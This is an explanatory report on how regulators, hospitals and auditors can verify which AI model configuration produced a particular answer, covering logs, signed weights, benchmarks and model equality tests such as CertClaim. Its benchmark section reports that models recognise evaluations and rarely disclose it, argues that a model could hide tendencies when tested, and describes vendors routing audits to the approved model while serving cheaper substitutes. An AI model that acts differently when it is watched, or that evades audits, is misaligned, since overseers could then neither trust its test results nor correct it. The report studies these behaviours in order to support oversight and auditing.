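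### Banks and state laws

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models, with SR 26-2. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications must therefore use its own risk management and governance to choose controls.

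For the models it covers, the guidance recommends an inventory, documentation, validation by independent experts and continued monitoring of results. Regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods from the banks that buy it. It asks banks to learn how the product works and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. For a credit model, the comparison can reveal a decline in accuracy once enough borrowers have repaid or defaulted. The bank would probably not notice a vendor's change that left average accuracy the same, even if the change reversed the decision on a particular applicant.

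Three states directly regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor might examine how a developer tracks its models, which would give the assessor useful background. But California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so harm to a single patient falls far below the threshold.

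| Regime | Evidence | Who produces it | Closest of the five claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 and 15 | Technical documentation, test reports, stated accuracy | Provider | The model is safe for this use, with a declaration about its training |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Logs of relevant events | Provider and deployer | This answer came from this configuration, on the operator's word |
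| FDA change control plans | Planned changes, test protocol, impact assessment | Device maker | Each new version is safe for this use |
| FDA discussion paper (not guidance) | Possible re-benchmarking and master files | Device maker, and model developer if willing | The product remains safe for this use |
| SR 26-2 (excludes generative AI) | Inventory, validation, monitoring | Bank | The model is fit for its purpose |
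| State laws on frontier models | Safety frameworks and incident reports, with audits in Illinois | Developer and, in Illinois, auditor | None, for a particular hospital's system |

### Why the rules stop short of proof

Missing technology explains part of this gap. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024, before most methods for proving a large model's calculation existed, so they could hardly have made such proofs compulsory. But hashes are much older, and regulators elsewhere already use them. UN Regulation No. 156, which has governed software updates in vehicles since 2021, requires manufacturers to keep a register of the software in each approved vehicle type, including data for checking the software's integrity, such as hash values. Annex IV could have required the same, but the law leaves out even this easier part of the proof, which suggests that technology was not the only obstacle.

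The easy part also takes little computing. At 1 GB per second, the hospital could hash its 140 GB of weights in 140 seconds, and it would need to do so only when it loaded the model. A record with ten hashes for every answer would take 320 bytes, or 16 MB a day for the triage assistant. ISO/IEC warns that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. A log of every internal number would certainly do so, but a short record of hashes would not. Proving all 50,000 daily answers cryptographically with Lim and Yong's method would occupy hundreds of machines, which is a good reason not to demand it.

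Keeping approvals up to date could cost far more than the computing. If a regulator approved one exact configuration, down to the version of every software library, a hospital would leave its certified state whenever it installed a security fix. It would have to choose between running an unapproved system and running a vulnerable one. Change control plans exist largely to avoid this kind of problem. A regulator could require a record of every configuration without approving each one, but it would then need rules for judging which differences matter.

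Trade secrecy is an obstacle to disclosure, as both the banking guidance and the proposal for master files show. It is a weaker objection to a hash or a commitment, which identifies the model without revealing its weights. Registered hashes would still reveal how often a vendor changes its model and whether two customers receive the same one, which some vendors may not want customers to know. The FDA could keep the register confidential, as it does with master files for other products.

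The remaining explanation, that the law does not require such evidence, is convincing for companies, since a vendor has little reason to produce evidence that no regulator, court or customer asks for. The most likely reason lawmakers have not required it is that they designed these rules to control products and the organisations behind them. A regulator reviews a type of device before it is sold and then watches for patterns of harm. Courts and insurers handle disputes about single events and have to rely on whatever records the product kept.

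### The case for documents and liability

Regulators can defend this division of labour because they have limited staff, and proof of which configuration is running would not show whether it works well. Improving clinical tests may prevent more harm than spending the same time on hashes. Documentation also works with any technology, while a law that named a particular proof method could be out of date before it took effect.

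Liability law can then deal with missing evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The family would not have to prove which model gave the answer. Makers have a reason to keep good records because they would bear the consequences of having none.

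This works against missing records much better than against false ones. Let $g$ be what a vendor gains by secretly serving a smaller model, $L$ the penalty if someone proves it, and $q$ the probability of that happening. The threat of liability deters the vendor only if

$$qL > g.$$

If a vendor gains $1 million from a violation and has a 1% chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter it. Without independent evidence of the running state, the chance of being caught may be very low, because the vendor writes the logs that would expose the violation. Proof and liability therefore work better together, because evidence that the vendor cannot alter raises the chance of being caught, so a smaller penalty is enough.

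Honest mistakes are even harder to address through liability. Anthropic, for instance, had nothing to gain from its routing error and took time to find the cause. A penalty can encourage a company to look for such faults, but a log that records only the intended model will be wrong whenever a different model runs.

The argument for relying on documents and liability is strong against requiring cryptographic proof of every answer, but much weaker against requiring that hashes of weights, adapters and hidden prompts be registered and that an outside party timestamp a summary of each day's log. Regulators could add both requirements to the existing documentation with little extra burden, and a court could then check the hospital's account against these records.

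## What model cards, logs and signed files prove

When the assessor asks for evidence, they will probably first receive a model card, a log and a version name. A careful hospital may add a signed copy of the weights. The value of each depends on who wrote or signed it and what an outsider can check.

### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed model cards, short documents that give a trained model's test results, including separate results for different groups of people. The developer usually writes the card, and outsiders often can't check its claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that puts many models through the same tests. Of these claims, 38.1% were well supported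 (uncertainty range 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields specifically about safety, but only 106 had a policy on acceptable uses. A model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance terms its card contained, so a hospital can't assume that a widely used model has thorough documentation. Counting terms is a crude measure and probably overstates how thorough the cards are, because a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" adds to the count even if the developer reports no test.

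Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which other models shaped theirs. If a developer trained its model on text generated by another company's model, for example, and didn't disclose this, the hospital can't tell where some of the model's behavior came from.

Even a perfect model card would not settle the dispute, because the developer wrote it before the nurse asked her question. The card also describes a model, while the hospital runs a system with prompts, adapters and routing. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft on AI documentation from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work.

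### Logs

The hospital's log is much closer to the event. It might contain the time, request number, model version and triage level for the disputed answer. But if the version comes from a configuration file that an engineer forgot to edit after replacing the weights, the log will show the wrong version without anyone having lied.

A hash chain protects a log against later changes. The hash of each entry $e$ also covers the hash before it:

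$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(h_1 \,\|\, e_2), \qquad h_3 = H(h_2 \,\|\, e_3)$$

| Entry | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 13:55, server loaded version 3.1 | $h_1$ |
| $e_2$ | 14:02, request 8812, level 4 | $h_2$ |
| $e_3$ | 14:03, request 8813, level 2 | $h_3$ |

After the complaint, an administrator changes "level 4" to "level 3" in the second entry. The new text no longer matches $h_2$. If the administrator also replaces $h_2$, then $h_3$ stops matching, because the software calculated it from the old $h_2$.

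The administrator can get around this by recalculating $h_3$ too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a system for keeping such logs, acknowledges this weakness and proposes storing the latest hash somewhere outside the operator's control. If an outsider received $h_3$ on the day of the answer, the rewritten chain will end in a different value, which will reveal the edit.

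Checking the chain would not reveal a first entry that was false when it was written. If the server had really loaded version 3.2 at 13:55, $h_1$ would still be the correct hash of that false entry. The later hashes would all follow from it, and the outsider's copy of $h_3$ would match.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on software that runs AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. They added a hash chain to one such product and made the product write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed its check all 28 times. They also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16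 verdicts and also found no such record.

Reading a log carefully does not reliably reveal whether it has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and had three human readers review each original and each altered copy. By majority vote, the readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

Zhao distinguishes a log's integrity (nobody has changed its entries) from its completeness (every event has an entry). Signatures and hash chains protect only integrity. In the *Hearsay* tests, SWE-agent, a widely used product, failed to record some of the model's replies in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. The records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second record outside the product.

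That second record was also the best defence against tampering. In one set of tests, comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The hospital has a similar second record if its patient record system stores the triage level independently, or if a network gateway copies each request and reply. Either could confirm that the assistant returned level 4 at 14:02, but not which weights produced the answer.

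An outsider can keep the log's hashes without keeping the log itself. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead of a chain, so each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers the entire log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies only the hashes beside the path from that entry to the top. For a log with 80 million entries, this cut the proof from as much as 800 MB to 3 KB. A proof for one of the triage assistant's 4.5 million entries would need at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

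The design assumes that the operator may be dishonest and might show different people different versions of the log. Auditors therefore have to compare the top hashes they receive and demand proof that each new version extends the last. The operator can also delete old entries by agreed rules and prove that it deleted nothing else. A hospital with a 30-day limit on keeping chats could delete the text and keep a commitment to it. If the patient's record contained a copy of the text, the assessor could then check that copy against the log.

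### Training logs

A developer's training log has the same strengths and weaknesses. It might contain the hash of every dataset, the model's error at regular intervals and the hash of each checkpoint. If the developer chains these entries and gives the latest hash to an outsider during training, it can't replace them unnoticed after the approval. But the developer's own software writes the entries, so the developer could train on dataset D plus the approving body's test cases and log only D.

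C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* proposes a more structured record. C2PA is a standard better known for labels that show where images and videos came from. Under its guidance, the signed record for each checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the training data. An assessor with access to the files could hash them to confirm that they are the ones listed, but would still be relying on the developer's claim that this data turned one checkpoint into the next.

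Public bodies often lack the expertise to investigate such a claim. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that government agencies have few AI experts, if any, and advises lawmakers to require a disclosure only if it can already be verified or they also create a way to verify it.

### Version names

In the vendor variant, the hospital's log contains whatever model name the vendor returned. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model producing an answer was the one the company had tested. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which dated version OpenAI tested.

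Companies intentionally switch some model names to new versions over time. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024, and over 19 months the name referred to ten documented releases in turn. Only two of the nine companies published a central list matching such names to dated versions. A hospital that logged "deepseek-chat" would have to work out which version it had used from DeepSeek's release notes.

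A model's operating state can change while its version name stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded the answers of several Claude models while customers kept using the same model names. In spring 2026, three further changes affected Anthropic's coding product Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic published the dates and causes of all six.

| Fault or change | Models | Dates | What changed in the operating state |
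|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, 2025 (first fix) | Routing |
| An error in server settings made unlikely tokens probable | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28; August 25 to September 2, 2025 | Serving software |
| New code for picking tokens triggered a fault in the compiler, which translates code for the chip | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 | From August 25 or 26 to September 4; to September 12, 2025 | Sampling and serving software |
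| The default reasoning effort went from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 to April 7, 2026 | Settings |
| The software kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 to April 10, 2026 | Text sent to the model |
| A new line limited the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | April 16 to 20, 2026 | Hidden prompt |

Anthropic reported the share of requests or users affected only for the routing fault. A routine change on August 29 raised the affected share of Sonnet 4 requests from 0.8% to a peak of 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The affected share also varied by where customers bought the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

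The routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. A nurse who doubted a level 4 rating and asked again might have received a second rating from the same faulty configuration.

A hash of the weights would not have exposed the second or third fault, because the changes were in the software around them. The third fault would also have been hard to reconstruct. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and switching on debugging tools could make it appear or disappear. Anthropic believes it may have affected some Sonnet 4 requests but could not reproduce it there, even with full access to its systems. An outside assessor would have had little chance of establishing whether it affected a particular answer.

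The three 2026 changes were made in Anthropic's products. Anthropic says they did not affect its API, which other companies use to reach its models, or the underlying inference systems. A hospital that used the API directly would have avoided all three changes, but one that bought a finished product might not have. In that case, the vendor's inference logs could be accurate and still omit what had changed.

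Customers depended on Anthropic to tell them what had happened. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a page of public status notices, marked the 2025 incident as resolved on September 17, 43 days after the first fault began. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a detailed account. If a vendor had found the same faults and not disclosed them, its customers' logs would still have shown the correct model names.

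### Signed weights

An assessor can check a signature on the weights by calculation. Signatures are needed because, as Google (2025) explains, nobody can tell by looking at a set of weights whether an attacker has altered it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common format for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format.

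The hospital's 140 GB of weights might come as 30 files of about 4.7 GB each, with smaller files for the tokenizer and configuration. Signing and checking them works as follows:

1. The signer's software hashes every file and lists the names and hashes.
2. It signs the list and saves the signature in a separate file, leaving the model as it was.
3. The hospital downloads everything and tells the checking software whose signature to expect.
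4. The software checks the signature on the list, then hashes the files again and compares the results, as PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* describes.

If the check succeeds, the files are exactly the ones that the signer listed.

The assessor still has to know who the signer is. The format accepts both company certificates and self-signed ones, so the hospital could sign its own altered weights and pass the check. The assessor should therefore get the expected signer's identity from the approval record, not from the hospital. The developer's signature shows that a release is official, but not that anyone approved it for triage, so the approving body has to sign the list itself or include the hashes in its approval.

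If the hospital quantises the weights to 4 bits, the developer's signature does not cover the new files. Sharif cites research in which attackers planted harmful weights in quantised models with an 88.7% success rate, and the models passed standard security checks. The hospital should therefore submit the quantised files for approval and have the approving body sign them too.

Tools for signing models are ready to use. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Replicate, a company that runs models for others, uses a hash of the content as the version name, so one name can't refer to two different files. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent among the other 15 companies they examined. Customers still rely on Replicate to run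 the version they request.

### Transparency logs and bills of materials

A signer could sign one file for the regulator and a different one for the hospital under the same model name. A transparency log makes this visible by recording signatures in public. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same kind of hash tree that Crosby and Wallach use, in which a change to any record changes the top hash. Anyone who kept an earlier top hash can detect a rewritten history. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a tool for publicly signing models in this way. A log entry would show the assessor that the signature existed before the complaint, but not that the hospital ever loaded the file.

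An AI bill of materials lists a system's components, such as its base model, adapters, datasets and software libraries. It can cover much more of the operating state than a signature on the weights alone. But C2PA warns that files in SPDX 2.3, a common format for listing software components, carry no signature, so an attacker can change both a component and its listed hash. C2PA proposes signing the list to address this.

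C2PA's guidance also covers adapters. An adapter's record would name its base model and the data used to tune it. The assessor should check which hash function a list uses, because one of C2PA's examples uses SHA-1, and researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017.

A signed bill of materials could reveal the adapter that a hash of the weights would miss, if the hospital had listed it. The signature would be valid even if whoever compiled the list had left something out.

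### From the disk to the processor

All these signatures apply to files on a disk, but the server answered the nurse using weights held in the processors' memory. The check would succeed even if the server had loaded a different file from another folder. It would also succeed if the server had started a week earlier, before an engineer put the approved file in place, and was still using the old weights.

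An assessor who hashes the disk three months after the answer learns only what is on the disk that day. OpenSSF quotes Maruseac's advice to verify a model every time someone uses it, and a hospital that did so would catch many honest mistakes. But the result of each check would go into the hospital's own log, which brings back the problem of the false first entry. Closing this gap requires a measurement that the hospital's administrators cannot forge, which attested hardware is designed to provide.

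### The disputed answer

In the self-hosted variant, the assessor hashes the files on the hospital's server, and the hashes match the list that the approving body signed. This proves the first of the five claims, that the file on the server was the approved file on the day of the check. The log shows version 3.1 on the day of request 8812. If an outsider received the log's latest hash that evening, nobody has changed the entry since. The patient's record confirms level 4 at 14:02.

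The second claim, that this answer came from this configuration, remains unproven because only the hospital's software recorded what was in memory at 14:02. Zhao would call such a claim undecidable and have the auditor name the missing record, which here is an independent record of the weights, adapters, prompts and settings in use at that moment.

The same documents could still be strong evidence against the hospital. If its log showed version 3.2 when only 3.1 had approval, the assessor would have good reason to believe it, since a hospital is unlikely to forge evidence against itself. An assessor can therefore use such logs to find an honest hospital's mistakes, but not to confirm that it made none.

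In the vendor variant, the assessor has no weights to hash, so they must take the vendor's word for even the first claim unless the vendor lets an outsider examine its files. The evidence for the request and the reply is better, because the hospital and the vendor may each have kept a copy. If the copies match, the assessor can be fairly sure what the hospital sent and what came back. The assessor can learn the configuration behind the reply only from the model name the vendor returned and the vendor's own logs, and in August 2025 a reply could carry the correct model name even if a request had gone to the wrong server.

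## Why benchmark scores cannot prove the running state

A hospital with no independent record of its server's configuration may offer test results instead. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with agreed answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Suppose the approving body tested the triage assistant on 1,000 patient notes before approval, and it rated 90% of them correctly. After the family complains, the hospital repeats the test, gets 90% again and argues that the model must be the same one. The second score suggests that the model isn't badly broken, but for several reasons it doesn't show which model is running.

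### The score belongs to the copy tested

LMArena is a public website that rates chatbots by having people compare answers from two of them and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025 Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quotes in *llama 4*, gave a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That rating was above GPT-4o's and slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on LMArena was not the one Meta had released.

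In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. These showed longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

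Anyone who downloaded the weights because of the 1417 rating received a different model from the one that was rated. Meta's word "experimental" was a warning, but it did not identify which file was tested. A tester can solve this part of the problem by publishing the tested file's hash beside the score, but the assessor would still need to know which file the server was using when it answered the nurse.

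### Different models can share a score

By retesting its own running system, the hospital at least tests the right copy. But a score reduces 1,000 answers to one number, and many patterns of right and wrong answers give the same number. For 900 right answers out of 1,000, there are

$$\binom{1000}{900} \approx 6 \times 10^{139}$$

such patterns. Suppose that 40 of the notes describe chest pain. The approved model gets 4 of these wrong and the running model gets 24 wrong, but the running model makes 20 fewer mistakes on sprained ankles. Both score 90%, though the second is much more dangerous for a patient with chest pain.

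*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) measured the distance between the outputs of copies of the same open models from different companies. On a programming test, differences in accuracy explained only about 39% of the variation in these distances. The copies in one pair would have looked alike from their scores alone because both did badly, but one wrote incorrect code and the other produced nonsense followed by a string of exclamation marks.

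Research has shown that a model can pass its tests at full precision and behave differently after quantisation, so a good score at 16 bits does not prove that the 4-bit version would perform as well.

### One model can have different scores

The same weights can also produce different scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes tests in 12 settings, which combined two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. The software always picked the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences.

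With a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on problems from a 2024 American school mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across the settings, and answer length varied by up to 9,000 tokens, according to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Models that write out their reasoning before answering diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. Calculating at 32 bits removed most of the effect.

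Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens a model picks, and all the later tokens depend on that choice. This has thousands of chances to happen in a long answer, so a triage assistant that writes a page of reasoning first is more exposed to it than one that returns a single digit. In either case, a changed score doesn't prove that somebody changed the weights.

Scores also vary by chance, depending on which notes are selected. At 90% accuracy, a score from 1,000 notes has a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If each round used different notes, the assessor would need nearly 15,000 per round to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 89%.

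### A clean test can miss rare failures

The hospital might offer a stronger result, such as 1,000 tests without a single dangerous error. Suppose the assistant makes such errors with probability $p$, independently from one note to the next. The probability that $n$ tests reveal none is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To find how large $p$ could be, the assessor looks for the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

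$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, after 1,000 tests without a dangerous error, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such errors is at most 0.3%. At 50,000 answers a day, that could mean up to 150 dangerous errors a day, or 13,500 among the 4.5 million answers given while the family was preparing its complaint. To lower the limit to one a day, the hospital would need 150,000 tests without a dangerous error.

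The limit also applies only to the mixture of notes tested. If 2% of the notes describe chest pain, the test contains 20 of them, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate for those notes. The assistant processes notes for about 1,000 patients with chest pain a day, so a perfect test result would be compatible with as many as 139 dangerous errors a day.

Anthropic's routing fault shows how a score can miss a change that affects only some requests. At the initial rate of 0.8%, about 8 of 1,000 test notes would have gone to the wrong servers. If those servers were 10 percentage points less accurate, the expected loss would be less than one correct answer in the whole test.

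### Models and operators can recognise tests

Everything so far assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

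Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. Earlier AISI tests found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from real ones using the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. This shows that the distinction is present inside the network, but it doesn't show that the distinction affects the model's answers.

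There is some evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic's automated audits linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed behaviour, or in which direction, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

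These findings may matter less for triage. A realistic note about chest pain looks like ordinary work, and a model that recognised it as a test might still give the same rating. The problem is worst when someone uses a test to show that a model has no hidden tendency. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that conceals the tendency whenever it recognises a test produces the same test results as a model without it. They accept that testing is often adequate for narrower properties, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified changes.

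A dishonest vendor can also detect tests and send them to the approved model while a cheaper model handles everything else. Lu and colleagues examined this risk for coding services by giving a simple text classifier ten leaked audits. The classifier then recognised at least 99.6% of audits made from invented tasks, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary requests. When the audits used real problem reports and the other requests came from the same projects, it recognised at most 1.1% of the audits, about what guessing would achieve. An approving body should therefore make its test notes resemble the notes nurses write.

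### Public tests wear out

A public benchmark loses value once its questions and answers enter models' training data. According to a September 2026 page by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

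A private set of triage notes would stay useful longer, but in the vendor variant every test sends the notes to the vendor, which could train a later model on them. The approving body can avoid this by writing new notes for each round. It then has to allow for differences in difficulty between rounds, which makes a small change in the model even harder to detect.

### Model equality testing

An assessor can best answer these objections by using repeated tests to look for change instead of measuring quality. The assessor can compare answers from the approved model with answers from the running service to check whether both sets could have come from the same source. This comparison uses the whole text of each answer, so it can reveal differences that don't appear in a score. It also needs no cooperation from the vendor.

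Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a formal test in 2024. Let $P$ be the approved model's distribution of answers, meaning the probability it gives to every possible answer, and let $Q$ be the running service's. For the prompts $x$ in the test, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \qquad H_1: P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x).$$

The assessor sends the same prompts to both and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Software then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. If this count is $k$, the distance between the two sources is

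$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The first two terms measure how well each source agrees with itself, and the last measures how well they agree with each other.

Suppose the approved model rates a note as level 3 with probability 60% and level 4 with probability 40%, while the running model's probabilities are 80% and 20%. Two answers from the approved model match 52% of the time, two from the running model match 68% of the time, and an answer from one matches an answer from the other 56% of the time. The distance is $0.52 + 0.68 - 2 \times 0.56 = 0.08$. It would be zero if the models were identical.

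The distance measured from a small sample is rarely exactly zero, even for identical models. The software therefore shuffles the answers between the two piles many times and recalculates the distance after each shuffle. If the source made no difference, the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one. The assessor rejects $H_0$ if the p-value is at most $\alpha$, a limit chosen in advance. This limit is also the maximum probability of flagging an honest service.

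In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at $\alpha = 0.05$, using 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. The differences included quantisation and watermarking, which slightly changes the choice of words so that a company can recognise its own text. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning used computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. It could well detect the change if a hospital fine-tuned its model and forgot to update the version number.

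They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. A service passed if its answers were compatible with the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 services failed at $\alpha = 0.01$, including every Perplexity service tested. Some services' answers differed from those of the published weights by as much as a different model's would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the output. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed, but the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.

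### CertClaim

A test with a single reference can wrongly flag an honest service when an approval allows several configurations. Lu and colleagues tried six existing methods on services running Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, in nine configurations that an honest provider might use. Three of the methods, including Gao and colleagues' test, flagged every audit of an honest service with the model's reasoning mode switched off. More data made this worse, because a larger sample makes a harmless difference easier to detect.

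Their own method, CertClaim, appeared in November 2026. Its null hypothesis is that the service runs the claimed model in one of the authorised configurations, and the alternative is that it runs another model. The list of configurations serves the same purpose as the set $C(t)$ in the assessor's claim. An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor writes down the claimed model and its authorised configurations. The experiments used between six and nine for each model.
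2. The auditor runs the genuine model in every configuration on 4 to 16 batches of coding tasks and records its behaviour.
3. The auditor gives the suspected service one new batch. This has three tasks in two versions each, with at most 50 model calls per version, or 300 in total. The software records such things as the order in which the model inspects, edits and tests files.
4. The auditor sends separate short prompts that reveal more about the weights. For two of the three open models, one set consisted of 400 prompts at two temperatures, or 800 requests.
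5. For each configuration $g$, the software combines all the evidence into a p-value, $p_g$. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if every $p_g$ is at most 0.05.

The last step protects an honest provider. Such a provider is using some authorised configuration $g^*$, though the auditor doesn't know which. The auditor can reject the claim only if $p_{g^*}$ is also small, so

$$\Pr\left[\max_g p_g \le 0.05\right] \le \Pr\left[p_{g^*} \le 0.05\right] \le 0.05.$$

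Requiring both kinds of evidence to match the same configuration also makes cheating harder. A substitute might match the approved model's behaviour in one configuration and its answers to the short prompts in another, but this rule would reject it. When the provider served a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B with authorised settings, the rule caught it in every audit. A rule that let each kind of evidence match a different configuration caught it in only 66.7% of audits.

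The experiments covered eight claimed models, 44 models in all and 18 combinations of model, software and tasks. The measured rate of false accusations ranged from 0% to 7.1% (6 of 84 audits), and the highest figure is compatible with a true rate of 5%. The method ranked an audit of a substitute as more suspicious than an audit of an honest service 99.2% of the time on average, while none of the six earlier methods reached 77%.

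| What the provider does | How often CertClaim detects it |
|---|---|
| Serves a 4-bit copy of Qwen3.5-27B | 100% with one batch |
| Does the same, but the auditor uses only the behaviour on coding tasks | At most 17.5%, even with four batches |
| Does the same, but answers half of the short prompts with the genuine model | 15% with one batch |
| Sends 30% of calls for GPT-5.6 Sol to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini | 50% with one or four batches |
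| Blends up to 25% of an older version's weights into Devstral, another open model | Almost never |

The last row reflects a limit on every method of this kind. Lu and colleagues proved that the probability of detecting a substitute can't exceed the false-accusation limit by more than the statistical distance between the substitute's answers and those of some authorised configuration. If the answers are nearly identical, no analysis of them can reliably tell the models apart. Such a substitute may do little harm on average, but it is still not the approved model.

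For closed models, the auditor also has to get the reference answers from the vendor's service. This works when the suspect is a reseller. If the hospital suspects the vendor itself, it should collect reference answers on the day of approval and give a copy to an outsider. The stored answers would remain usable after the vendor retired the model. Lu and colleagues tested coding services, so someone would also have to recalibrate the method on triage notes.

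### What a rejection and a pass mean

A rejection means the service's answers differ from those of every authorised configuration by more than chance would usually explain. It does not show whether the cause was another model, a hidden prompt or a software fault. Any of these would matter for an approval that covers only the listed configurations.

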